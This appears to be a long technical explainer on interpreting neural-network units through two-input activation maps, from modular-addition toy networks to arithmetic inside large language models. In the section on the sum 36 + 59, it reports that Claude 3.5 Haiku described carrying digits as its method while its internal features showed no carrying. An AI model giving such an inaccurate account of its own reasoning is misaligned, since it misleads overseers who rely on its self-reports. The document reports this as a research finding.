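The activation function can mix the two inputs, but for a single ReLU unit it can only do so much. Take any two pairs (a, b) and (c, d) and swap their second numbers. The total pre-activation stays the same:

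z(a, b) + z(c, d) = g(a) + h(b) + g(c) + h(d) = z(a, d) + z(c, b)

If the unit is active on (a, b) and (c, d), both terms on the left are positive, and so is their sum. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the unit is also active on (a, d) or (c, b). *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, calls this the parallelogram constraint. Its example is a unit meant to detect "sum = 5". If the unit is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The paper uses the constraint to explain intermediate steps found in a language model doing addition.

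On a map, the four pairs are the corners of a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. If two opposite corners are bright and the other two are completely dark, the map can't belong to a ReLU unit that simply adds a contribution from a to one from b. The same argument works for sigmoid and tanh, with any threshold between bright and dark, because both functions are increasing. For p = 2, the argument extends the earlier result about XOR from a plain weighted sum to a single unit with any of these activation functions.

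A unit that responds to every pair with a given sum must also respond to many pairs with other sums. Suppose it is active on all p pairs whose sum is s modulo p. Any two of those pairs are opposite corners of a rectangle whose other two corners have the wrong sum. Each wrong pair belongs to exactly one such rectangle, so the p(p − 1) wrong pairs form p(p − 1)/2 couples, and the unit must be active on at least one member of each couple. With p = 59, it would have 59 correct responses and at least 1,711 false ones. It could have fewer false responses only by missing some of the correct pairs.

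In a transformer, whether the constraint applies depends on what happens before the hidden units. The attention step gathers information from several input positions, and it can multiply quantities as well as add them. Exoo and colleagues found that their network's hidden units receive very nearly the sum of one vector computed from a and another computed from b, whatever else is in the input. When they kept only that sum, the hidden units and the output weights, the network still got 99.94% of all pairs right, with about two errors in 3,481. The constraint therefore applies to these units almost exactly.

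### Two units with p = 8

Since no single unit can report the sum, the work has to be spread over several. A small example with p = 8 shows how. Let x = 2πa/8 and y = 2πb/8, and take two units with the following pre-activations:

cosine unit: cos x + cos y

sine unit: sin y − sin x

Suppose that the activation function squares the pre-activation, as in many theoretical studies of this task.

| a, b | Sum modulo 8 | Cosine unit | Sine unit | Half the sum of the squares |
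|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 7 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 2 |
| 2, 6 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 3, 5 | 0 | −1.41 | −1.41 | 2 |
| 4, 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1.71 | 0.71 | 1.71 |
| 2, 7 | 1 | 0.71 | −1.71 | 1.71 |

For pairs with the same sum, the cosine unit takes values from one end of its range to the other, but the last column doesn't change. Expanding the squares shows why. Since cos² x + sin² x = 1, and likewise for y,

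½[(cos x + cos y)² + (sin y − sin x)²] = 1 + cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 1 + cos(x + y)

and x + y is 2π(a + b)/8, so the result depends only on the sum.

The cosine unit's squared map has bright spots at (0, 0) and (4, 4), so a reader would probably label it "both numbers near 0, or both near 4". The sine unit's squared map has bright spots at (2, 6) and (6, 2), which suggests "one number near 2 and the other near 6". Both labels are accurate. But the cosine unit's square is a wave in the sum, 4 cos²((x + y)/2), multiplied by a wave in the difference, cos²((x − y)/2). The sine unit's square is the same wave in the sum multiplied by sin²((x − y)/2). Adding the two squares leaves only the wave in the sum, because the squares of a cosine and a sine of the same angle add up to 1, but you can't tell from either map alone that the difference will cancel.

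The sine unit's map also breaks the rectangle rule. It has its maximum at (2, 6) and (6, 2) and is zero at (2, 2) and (6, 6). No ReLU unit could produce this pattern, but squaring makes it possible because −2 and +2 both become 4.

One such pair of units does not identify the sum, because sums of 1 and 7 both give 1.71. Two more units, with a replaced by a − 2, produce 1 + sin(x + y), and the cosine and sine together determine the sum. The output layer can then score each candidate answer c by cos(2π(a + b − c)/8), which is largest when c is the correct answer.

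ReLU units achieve the same thing less neatly. A ReLU unit's activation is half of z plus half of |z|, and expanding |cos x + cos y| into waves gives approximately

0.41 + 0.5 cos x + 0.5 cos y + 0.27 cos(x + y) + 0.27 cos(x − y) + smaller terms

ReLU creates a wave in the sum that the pre-activation lacked, along with an equally strong wave in the difference and other unwanted terms. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, when p is an odd prime, the unwanted terms average out with enough units. In the proof, each unit has two random phases, φ₁ and φ₂, and its weight to candidate c is a cosine with phase φ₁ + φ₂. Only the wave in the sum also has this phase, so it adds up across units while the other terms cancel on average. As the number of units grows, the probability of a correct answer tends to 1. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) calls the equivalent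 process in trained networks a majority vote.

### Putting the numbers in a different order

A speckled map and a map with one broad spot can show the same kind of unit. The network does not depend on the order of the numbers on the axes, so we can rearrange them. For a unit with frequency f, if we move the column for a to position f × a modulo p and rearrange the rows in the same way, the wave cos(2πfa/p) completes a single cycle across the map.

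With p = 59 and f = 11, the number 1 moves to position 11. Position 1 holds the number 43, because 11 × 43 = 473, which is one more than a multiple of 59. From the left, the columns are 0, 43, 27, 11, 54 and so on, each 43 more than the last, modulo 59. McCracken and colleagues call 43 the step size. It is easy to reverse the mapping by moving a to position 43 × a, which gives a wave of frequency 3 instead of the intended 1. The paper's printed definition, taken literally, does this, although its plots have the correct frequency.

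The speckle comes from the order in which we list the numbers. For a prime p, all frequencies from 1 to (p − 1)/2 are equivalent except for that order. The inputs are whole numbers, so there are no values between 7 and 8 for a coarse grid to miss.

Reordering can also make a map look smooth when the unit has not learned a wave. Sorting the columns by g(a) and the rows by h(b) turns any first-layer unit's map into a smooth ramp, even if the unit's weights are random. Multiplying by f is much more restrictive because it uses the same rule on both axes, keeps pairs with equal sums on common diagonals, and allows only 29 different choices for p = 59. If one of those choices makes the map smooth, that is evidence of a real wave.

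When p is not prime, some frequencies can't be slowed down to a single cycle, and their maps repeat exactly. McCracken and colleagues use the example of f = 11 with a modulus of 66. The wave is cos(2πa/6), so the unit responds only to the remainder when a is divided by 6, and the eleven numbers that share each remainder give exactly the same value. With a modulus of 67, the repeats are only approximate. They found no meaningful difference in behaviour between the two kinds of unit, which led them to describe the whole network as an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a classical result by which several remainders together determine a number.

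A striking use of reordering comes from *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which studies a transformer that multiplies modulo a prime. Every prime p has a number whose powers leave all the non-zero remainders when divided by p. With p = 7, the powers of 3 leave remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. A number's position in that list, counting from 0, is its discrete logarithm, and multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms modulo p − 1. For example, 2 × 6 leaves remainder 5, and the logarithms of 2 and 6 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, the logarithm of 5.

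With the numbers in their usual order, none of the transformer's 512 units had more than 85% of its Fourier energy at one frequency. When the numbers were sorted by discrete logarithm, 496 units did, and their maps showed diagonal stripes. Anyone who looked only at the usual order would have concluded that these units had no periodic structure. The idea of sorting by discrete logarithm came from knowing the mathematics of the task, and with a less familiar task it might not be clear which order to use.

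### How uniform the units are

McCracken and colleagues tested the simple-neuron formula more widely than anyone before them, using plain networks and transformers with up to four layers, many training settings, and both prime and composite moduli. The formula fits the great majority of first-layer units very well. In plain networks, they could replace every unit in every layer with fitted waves in a and b, and the networks still got every test pair right. This did not work in transformers, where units after the first layer also contain waves in a + b.

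The first layer has exceptions too. In narrow networks, some units have a weaker secondary frequency, but this becomes rarer as the layer gets wider. In layers far wider than the task needs, a few units have a frequency that is half a whole number.

The number of frequencies a network uses also depends on its design. Plain networks with one hidden layer and a separate input line for each number use all of them, 29 for p = 59. With learned embeddings or another hidden layer, the number falls to a handful and grows only with the logarithm of p. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why the number falls, but they show that a handful is enough. With p = 59 and only one frequency, the best wrong candidate gets 99.4% of the right answer's score. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong candidates, so adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap. If each frequency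 contributes at most 1 to a score, their formula gives five randomly chosen frequencies at least a 90% chance of putting the correct answer more than 0.5 ahead of every other candidate.

Whether training has to produce single-frequency units depends on the assumptions. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, prove that it does for a network with squared activations, trained on the complete table from a random start. The frequency that is dominant in a unit at the start almost always becomes its only one, and different units end up with different frequencies. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single ReLU unit trained on the complete table need not settle on one frequency. The two results are compatible because the activation functions differ and a single unit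 could never solve the task anyway. But the counterexample means that the proof can't simply be extended to ReLU.

Training settings also affect the maps. *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026) correlates each of 512 units with each of 48 frequencies. Units trained with the paper's penalty form groups, one per frequency, while units trained without it show only diffuse correlations, with no preferred frequency. So clean egg-carton maps are common in networks that have learned the task well, but the task alone does not guarantee them.

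A strong frequency in the weights might not contribute to the network's answer. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tests this for p = 31 by keeping or removing the strongest input frequencies and measuring accuracy, with randomly chosen frequencies as a control. Both networks it compares rely on a small set of frequencies.

### Clocks and pizzas

The longest-running disagreement is about how networks combine the two numbers. Nanda and colleagues described an algorithm, later named the "clock", that places each number at an angle on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and computes the point at the sum of the two angles. This requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and attention could perform it. Zhong and colleagues (2023) then argued that some networks use a different algorithm, the "pizza", which takes the midpoint between the two points. The midpoint lies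 on a line through the centre whose direction gives the sum of the angles, but its distance from the centre is |cos((x − y)/2)|. When the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is at the centre and can't be used to find their sum. Zhong and colleagues found pizzas in transformers with fixed, uniform attention and clocks in those with learned attention.

Clock and pizza units should have different maps. A clock unit's pre-activation is a wave in a + b, so its map has diagonal stripes of constant brightness. A pizza unit's map is a grid of peaks and dips. Because the unit responds to a and b in the same way, its phases are equal and it has peaks on the diagonal a = b. The cosine unit in the p = 8 example is of this type, but the sine unit is not. A network that adds the two embeddings before its hidden units could not form the sine unit. Such a network can't cancel the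 dependence on a − b within one frequency, so it needs other frequencies to cover the pairs where the signal is weak.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the clock does not occur in practice. They trained four types of network on addition modulo 59 (703 of each, according to their appendix) and recorded where each unit's activation was highest. The peaks cluster around a = b in both kinds of transformer and in plain networks that add the embeddings. In plain networks that receive the embeddings side by side, the peaks are spread over the whole map. They also examined a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, the pre-activations of units with the same frequency form a filled disc, as midpoints would, whereas a clock would give a ring.

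This is good evidence about the first hidden layer. The map of a pure clock unit is equally bright along each stripe, so its peak would not tend to fall near a = b. The accompanying theorem adds less than it seems to, because it assumes that every unit is a simple neuron, which already excludes a wave in a + b. The result of Exoo and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their transformer had learned attention and still passed a plain sum to its hidden units.

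The broader claim, that all these networks run the same algorithm, is harder to accept. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves report that with learned attention some first-layer units also contain a wave in a + b. They compare network types with a statistical distance that is zero when two sets of measurements have the same distribution. The two kinds of transformer are only 0.03 apart when compared by the position of the peaks, but 0.78 apart on a measure proposed by Zhong and colleagues, which compares how the output responds to small changes in the two embeddings. On that measure both are also far from the plain networks that add embeddings. In a table caption in the appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the transformers are not performing vector addition, which is hard to reconcile with the main text.

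Not everyone has adopted the revision. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* still presents the clock as the established mechanism, and *Grokking Can Be Steered* describes hidden units as combining the inputs into cosines and sines of the sum. That description can be correct for a whole group of units under either account. If it applied to each unit separately, every first-layer map would show diagonal stripes, but most show an egg-carton pattern instead.

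## Maps of units in language models doing arithmetic

A language model turns its text into thousands of numbers before the first hidden unit, so no unit has just two inputs. Researchers still draw two-input maps of these units by fixing the wording of a prompt such as "36 + 59 =" and varying only the two numbers. The maps look much like the tables for modular addition, but language models learned from ordinary text, and addition is a tiny part of what they do.

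### From a prompt to a plane

A language model first splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words or symbols) and looks up a long list of numbers for each one. The prompt "226 − 68 =" has four tokens. The open models discussed here have a separate token for every whole number up to at least 360, so changing 226 to 227 replaces that token's whole list. Each layer then updates the list at every token in two steps. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of hidden units called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes the list at each token separately. Each hidden unit therefore has one activation per token.

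To draw a map, a researcher picks a unit and a token position, runs the same prompt with every pair of numbers, and records the unit's activation at that position each time. The operator and any surrounding words stay fixed.

The token position matters because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. At the first number, nothing about the second number is available, so a map drawn there could contain only vertical stripes. Maps are usually drawn at the equals sign, where both numbers are available and the answer has to come next. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced how the numbers get there in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. Three attention heads, which are separate parts of the attention step, each copy either the first number, the operator or the second number to the equals sign. Blocking what earlier tokens had passed to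 those three positions did not affect performance, so each copy carries information only about its own token.

A plot with one axis is enough to show activations at the numbers themselves. Nikankin and colleagues found one first-layer neuron that responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers ending in 8.

Researchers choose the wording of the prompt partly for convenience. Ameisen and colleagues put "calc:" before each sum because the smaller of their two models adds much better with it. The larger model doesn't need the prefix, but they kept it to compare the two. Nikankin and colleagues used bare sums without worked examples, because examples could activate parts of the model unrelated to arithmetic. Each map shows how a unit responds under one template, so a separate test is needed to check whether the pattern holds when the wording changes.

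The range of numbers plotted can also affect a map. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines the vectors that the open model GPT-J uses to represent the numbers from 0 to 360. Along the main direction in which these vectors vary, there is a sharp break at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently. An edge at 100 on one of its maps may therefore come from the way it represents numbers and have little to do with the sum. In a model that splits numbers into single digits, each axis would stand for several tokens, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions might not apply to such models.

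### Neurons as rules of thumb

Nikankin and colleagues published their maps in October 2024, and later studies adopted their method. They studied four open models (Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with both numbers ranging from 0 to 300. Each map has up to 301 × 301 = 90,601 cells, excluding pairs whose answer is negative or too large for a single token.

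The researchers chose which neurons to plot by measuring effects before looking at any maps. Their method, activation patching, runs the model on one prompt, such as "226 − 68 =", but overwrites part of its activity with values recorded on another, such as "21 + 17 =". If the probabilities then shift from the first prompt's answer towards the second's, that part affects the answer. Patching pointed to the MLPs in the second half of Llama 3 8B, at the equals sign. In a separate test that supported this result, a simple classifier could read the correct answer at that position only from layer 16 onwards.

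Patching the neurons in these layers one at a time then gave a ranking of their importance for each operator. The top 200 in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough for correct answers when every other neuron in those layers was held at its average activation. That is 3,200 neurons per operator across 16 layers. Roughly 45% of each operator's important neurons were important for that operator alone, so each operator needs its own maps.

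Many of the maps had patterns that people could name. The table lists the five types. Each map has the first number on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis.

| Type of rule | Example | Appearance on a map |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 | A band: vertical or horizontal for one number, diagonal for a result |
| Modulo | The first number is even | Evenly spaced stripes, or evenly spaced diagonals for a sum |
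| Digit pattern | A number has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place | Ten thin stripes between 102 and 192 |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | One line from the lower left to the upper right |
| Multiple results (division only) | The result is 4, 5 or 7 | Wedges that narrow towards the corner (0, 0) |

Pairs with the same sum lie on a line that slopes down from left to right, while pairs with the same difference lie on one that slopes up. The range rule in the table comes from a layer 24 neuron that responds to subtractions, so its band slopes up.

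A neuron's effect depends on its output vector, a fixed list of numbers that the model multiplies by the activation and adds to its running total. Nikankin and colleagues converted these vectors directly into scores for each possible answer. If a neuron's map depended on both input numbers, its output vector often raised the scores of answers that fitted the map. The layer-24 neuron, for instance, does this for answers from 150 to 180. If the map depended on only one input number, the output vector usually seemed to supply information to later layers.

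The researchers labeled thousands of neurons with an algorithm that compares each neuron with each possible rule. If a rule covers k prompts, the algorithm takes the k prompts on which the neuron is most active. The neuron matches the rule if at least 60% of those prompts fit it. For rules about answers, the algorithm first multiplies each activation by the neuron's score for the correct answer, so that the comparison reflects how much the neuron helps with that prompt. Of the selected neurons, 91% matched at least one rule.

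That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because 60% is a strict threshold for some rules and a loose one for others. A ten-number range covers a small share of the prompts, so a 60% overlap is far above chance. "The first number is even" covers half of them, so a neuron with no preference would overlap by about 50%, and one with a mild preference for even numbers would pass. Each neuron also has many rules it could match. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the list of rules contains only patterns people could recognise.

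Their ablation experiments are better evidence. For each rule, they set all the matching neurons to zero and tested the model on 100 prompts that fitted the rule and 100 that didn't, all of which it had answered correctly before. Accuracy on the fitting prompts started at 95% and fell by 29 points on average, more than on the other prompts. They attribute the limited drop to some neurons missing many of the prompts their rule covers, and to several other rules supporting each answer.

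For each prompt, they then removed neurons whose rules fitted that sum. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't fit. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. The labels therefore predict which groups of neurons matter for which sums, although this doesn't confirm the label of any single neuron.

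Nikankin and colleagues call the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics", in which many weak rules each raise the score of the correct answer slightly. To find out why it sometimes fails, they compared a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers. The incorrect answers had more matching neurons on average, but the combined effect of those neurons on the correct answer's score was slightly weaker. Predicting whether the model will get a sum right therefore requires knowing the size of each activation and the strength of each output vector, as well as which cells of each map are bright.

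### Operand plots and the sum 36 + 59

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label, so Ameisen and colleagues plot transcoder features instead. They train a separate network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs using units called features, almost all of which are zero at any moment. Each feature takes the model's state at one layer as input and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

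The operand plots cover the 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. Each plot shows one feature's activation at the equals sign. A vertical line means the feature responds to a particular value of a, and a horizontal line means it responds to a particular value of b. A feature that detected 59 in either position would show a cross.

Diagonals indicate a condition on the sum, and thinner diagonals mean a more precise condition. A feature for "the sum is near 92" has one broad diagonal band. A feature for "the sum ends in 5" has twenty thin diagonals, for the sums 5, 15 and so on up to 195.

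A regular grid of dots means that a feature responds to a particular combination of last digits. For example, one feature responds when one input ends in 6 and the other in 9, which is true of 200 of the 10,000 pairs. Ameisen and colleagues call this a lookup-table feature because it acts like one entry in a memorized table of single-digit sums. Five such entries (0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, 7 and 8) cover all 1,000 pairs whose sum ends in 5. Under the parallelogram constraint, a feature active on both 36 + 59 and 59 + 36 must also be active on 36 + 36 or 59 + 59, unless an earlier step has mixed the two numbers.

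For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues traced which features feed into which. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper, gives the following simplified account, in which an underscore stands for any digits before the last one:

1. On the last-digit path, features for _6 and _9 feed into the lookup-table feature for _6 + _9, which feeds into "the sum ends in 5".
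2. On the magnitude path, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into "the sum is near 92".
3. Both paths feed into features for a sum ending in 95, and the model outputs 95.

The estimate of 92 is wrong but close enough. The nearest numbers ending in 5 are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest. If the last digit is exact, any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is enough to identify the sum. The more detailed graph splits the magnitude path into a moderate-precision path and a low-precision path.

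When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. In that longer conversation, they found the same features active as before and no sign of carrying.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to the negative of their normal values, which is a stronger intervention than setting them to zero, and observed the rest of the model. Suppressing the _6 features shut down the whole last-digit path and left the "near 92" features mostly intact. Suppressing the magnitude features at the input did the reverse. This is good evidence that the two paths are separate.

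The wrong answers are harder to interpret. With _6 suppressed, the model confidently output 98. The tens digit is unchanged, and the 8 would fit if the remaining 9 had replaced the missing 6, since 9 + 9 = 18. But the same substitution predicts 92 when _9 is suppressed, since 6 + 6 = 12, and the model output 91. Ameisen and colleagues caution readers against relying on such numerology. The interventions also push features below zero, which never happens in normal use, so there is little reason to expect the model to do tidy arithmetic in that state.

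Suppressing later features made the answer less precise, in ways that matched the plots more closely. Without the _6 + _9 feature, the model's probability spread over a range of about five numbers. Suppressing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread it over a wider range, which Ameisen and colleagues tentatively attribute to the remaining "near 92" features.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the _6 + _9 feature is also active in a very different context, a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for _9 + _9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

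Ameisen and colleagues write that operand plots are complete descriptions of the features as functions on this restricted domain. This is true in the sense that, with the template and token position fixed, the activation depends only on a and b, and the plot shows its value for all 10,000 pairs. The plot doesn't cover other contexts, so it gives no indication that the feature in the citation example would also be active in a list of references.

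The plot also completely describes a transcoder feature, but the transcoder only approximates the model. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%. The graphs add correction terms to make up the difference, but nobody can interpret them. An operand plot also doesn't show what a feature does, so the researchers plot how strongly some features promote each number as an output. Addition is a favourable case too. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

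### Rules or waves

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition in language models as trigonometry. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99 and began with the list of numbers that a model holds for each whole number a. They found that they could describe this list well with nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With only one period T, the points would lie on a helix, circling while moving steadily in one direction. The paper also calls the version with four periods a "helix".

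They tested the description by patching. The model received a′ + b, a problem with a different first number, and the researchers replaced the list for a′ with the one the formula gives for a. If the formula captures what the model uses, the score for the answer a + b should rise. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's own list for a. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no real effect, so the result isn't simply due to nine terms being flexible enough to fit anything.

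A helix in a + b describes the model's state at the equals sign well. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as compelling evidence that all three models use the clock algorithm, which combines angles by rotation. They also fit the pre-activations of individual neurons using the same helix terms. They chose GPT-J for this analysis because its MLPs are simpler than Llama's, although it gets 80.5% of the sums right, compared with 98.0% for Llama 3.1 8B.

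A rule about last digits and a combination of waves can describe the same map. If waves in the sum with periods of 10, 5 and 2 are shifted so that all three peak when the sum ends in 5, they add up to 3 for sums that end in 5 and at most 0.5 for all other sums. A unit with a threshold between those two values has the same plot as a "sum ends in 5" feature. Ameisen and colleagues note that some of their important features have plots similar to those of Kantamneni and Tegmark's neurons.

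The two descriptions predict different responses at larger sums. A wave of period 100 that peaks at a sum of 92 peaks again at 192, where a rule for "near 92" would not apply. The two are hard to tell apart on a map from 0 to 99, because only seven pairs add up to 192, all in one corner. On a map from 0 to 300, the wave would produce six parallel bands and the rule would produce one. The straight-line term in the helix could dim some of the extra bands, but a larger map would still be a fairer test.

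Waves don't capture every pattern. Ameisen and colleagues found important features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, which have no simple description in terms of periods. Nikankin and colleagues argue more generally that periodic features are only part of the mechanism. The helix also does less well outside addition. It performed worse in patching than a general-purpose statistical summary with the same number of components for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

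The evidence for the clock is weaker than the evidence for the helix. A helix in a + b at the equals sign shows what form the answer takes, but not how the model calculated it. In the example with p = 8, two units that each squared a simple total produced a wave in the sum, and neither unit rotated anything. Many rules of thumb could also together produce a helix. It is still disputed whether the units contribute more or less independently, as "bag of heuristics" suggests, or form coordinated groups, one for each period.

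### Hours, months and two maps per neuron

In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (May 2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues looked for such groups in Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and the 24-hour clock. These are modular addition problems in everyday language, and Llama's lists for months and weekdays form circles, so one might expect waves that repeat every 12 months or every 7 days.

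When the model adds months, the waves repeat every 2, 5 or 10, as they do for ordinary numbers. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, as Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* explains for general readers. Feucht and colleagues checked this by moving part of the model's state from a question about months into an ordinary sum. In over 60% of cases, the model then output the total that the months question implied, such as 14, or 100 more than that total. It never output a month.

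Most of the addition takes place in the MLP of layer 18. Feucht and colleagues selected the neurons there whose output vectors point largely into the part of the model's state that carries the answer. This left 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%. Most of the errors in the second case came from sums of two large numbers, so the selection probably missed some neurons with long periods.

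A single map is a poor description of these neurons, because Llama's MLPs are gated. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the same inputs, called the gate (g) and the up value (u), and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU(z) = z·σ(z) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. A map of the activation shows only the product of the gate and up values, so a cell near zero could mean that the gate is closed or that the up value is small. Feucht and colleagues therefore draw two maps per neuron, one for the gate value g and one for the up value u. Each map has a row for each starting hour, month or weekday and a column for each number to add.

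About 17 of the 28 neurons have a "split" pattern on the cyclic questions, in which one factor depends on the starting point and the other on the number to add. For example, on questions about hours, one neuron's gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, which gives horizontal stripes. Its up value responds when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on, which gives vertical stripes. Their product is a grid of dots where the stripes cross, and the two separate maps show how the grid arises. The remaining neurons have mixed patterns, in which both factors depend on both inputs. On ordinary sums, all 28 neurons are mixed.

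Gated neurons multiply two factors, so they can do things that simpler units can't. If one factor is a wave in *a* and the other is a wave in *b*, two such neurons can together supply the products that the clock algorithm needs, though only approximately because of SiLU.

Gated neurons can also violate the parallelogram constraint. With g = 5.5 − (a + b) and u = (a + b) − 4.5, the activation is positive when two whole numbers add up to 5 and negative for every other sum. However, the activation is only about 0.16 for a sum of 5, compared with about −25 for a sum of 0, so other sums would dominate a map of this neuron.

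The maps show the base-10 mechanism. One neuron's up value is negative for seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June, and seventeen hours after 16:00. Shifting both numbers by 10 leaves the response the same, although neither the clock nor the calendar repeats every 10. A weekday axis has only seven rows, too few for a wave of period 10 to complete a cycle, so the questions about hours reveal the pattern much better.

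The neurons also work in groups. For example, those with a period of 5 have output vectors that point in different directions on a plane. The model multiplies each vector by its neuron's activation and adds the results, and the angle of the total gives the remainder when the arithmetic sum is divided by 5. A neuron's map shows when it contributes, but only the combined direction gives the remainder. This fits coordinated groups better than a collection of independent rules, though Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that involve adding.

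Two neurons with a period of 2 show how a map can mislead when it is read without the neuron's output vector. One is active when an even and an odd number add up to an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers add up to an even sum. Their output vectors point in almost exactly the same direction in the part of the model's state that carries the answer, but the second neuron's activations are always negative, so it pushes the opposite way. When Feucht and colleagues set both neurons to zero, probability shifted from the correct answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

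## What two inputs leave out when there are many

A 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit gives a network 784 inputs. A map varies two of them, so whoever draws it has to choose values for the other 782. In an operand plot, the fixed wording of the prompt supplies the remaining inputs, so this choice is easy to overlook.

### How held values move the edge

A first-layer unit with d inputs has the pre-activation z = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b. In a slice with xᵢ and xⱼ on the axes, every other input xₖ adds a constant wₖcₖ to z, where cₖ is its held value, and the unit's edge is the line

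wᵢxᵢ + wⱼxⱼ = −(b + Σ wₖcₖ)

where the sum runs over the held inputs. The left side is the same in every slice, so the edge never turns. The held values only shift it, as a change of bias would. Raising cₖ by an amount Δ moves the edge sideways by |wₖ|Δ/√(wᵢ² + wⱼ²), so the edge moves farthest when the plotted inputs have small weights.

Take a ReLU unit with four inputs between 0 and 1 and the pre-activation z = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 3x₄ − 1. With x₁ and x₂ on the axes, five choices of held values give these slices:

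| x₃ | x₄ | Edge | Where the unit is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | x₁ + 2x₂ = 1 | Three-quarters of the square |
| 0 | 0.5 | x₁ + 2x₂ = 2.5 | A small triangle in the upper right corner |
| 0 | 1 | x₁ + 2x₂ = 4 | Nowhere |
| 1 | 0 | x₁ + 2x₂ = −2 | Everywhere |
| 1 | 1 | x₁ + 2x₂ = 1 | Three-quarters of the square |

Someone who saw only the third slice would think the unit was dead. The first and last slices are identical even though both held values changed, because the contributions of x₃ and x₄ cancel. Two matching slices are therefore weak evidence that the held inputs don't matter.

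A pre-activation map still shows the direction of the edge when the edge is out of view. But the pre-activation maps of these five slices are all the same tilted plane, only higher or lower. If each map has its own colour scale, they look identical, so the shift is visible only on a shared scale.

In later layers, changing the values of the held inputs can change the shape of a map as well as shift it. Suppose a second-layer unit computes ReLU(A + B) from two first-layer units, A = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₃) and B = ReLU(x₂ + 2x₃ − 2), and all inputs lie between 0 and 1. When x₃ is held at 0, B is off and the activation equals x₁, so the contours are vertical. When x₃ is held at 1, A is off and the activation equals x₂, so the contours are horizontal. When x₃ is held at 0.5, both are off and the activation is 0 everywhere on the map.

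*FuNNscope* (Doknic and Möller, 2022) discusses similar plots of a network's error as its weights vary. Researchers often call these plots projections, which Doknic and Möller consider a misnomer. The plots show the exact values on one plane through a space with many dimensions, as a single MRI image shows one plane through a brain. A slice through a network's inputs is likewise exact on its own plane, but it contains no information about the rest of the space.

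### How little one map covers

If a first-layer unit weights all 784 inputs equally, the two on the axes carry 2/784, or 0.26%, of the total squared weight. Squared weight is a sensible measure because an input's share of it equals its share of the variance of z when the inputs are independent and have equal variance.

Suppose each input is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the bias makes z = 0 when every input is 0.5. In units of the common weight, the total from the 782 held inputs has a standard deviation of √(782/12), or about 8.1. The two plotted inputs can change z by at most 1 in either direction from its value at the middle of the map. The edge therefore crosses the map only if the held total is within 1 of its mean, which is true of about one random slice in ten. In the other nine, the unit is on everywhere or off everywhere.

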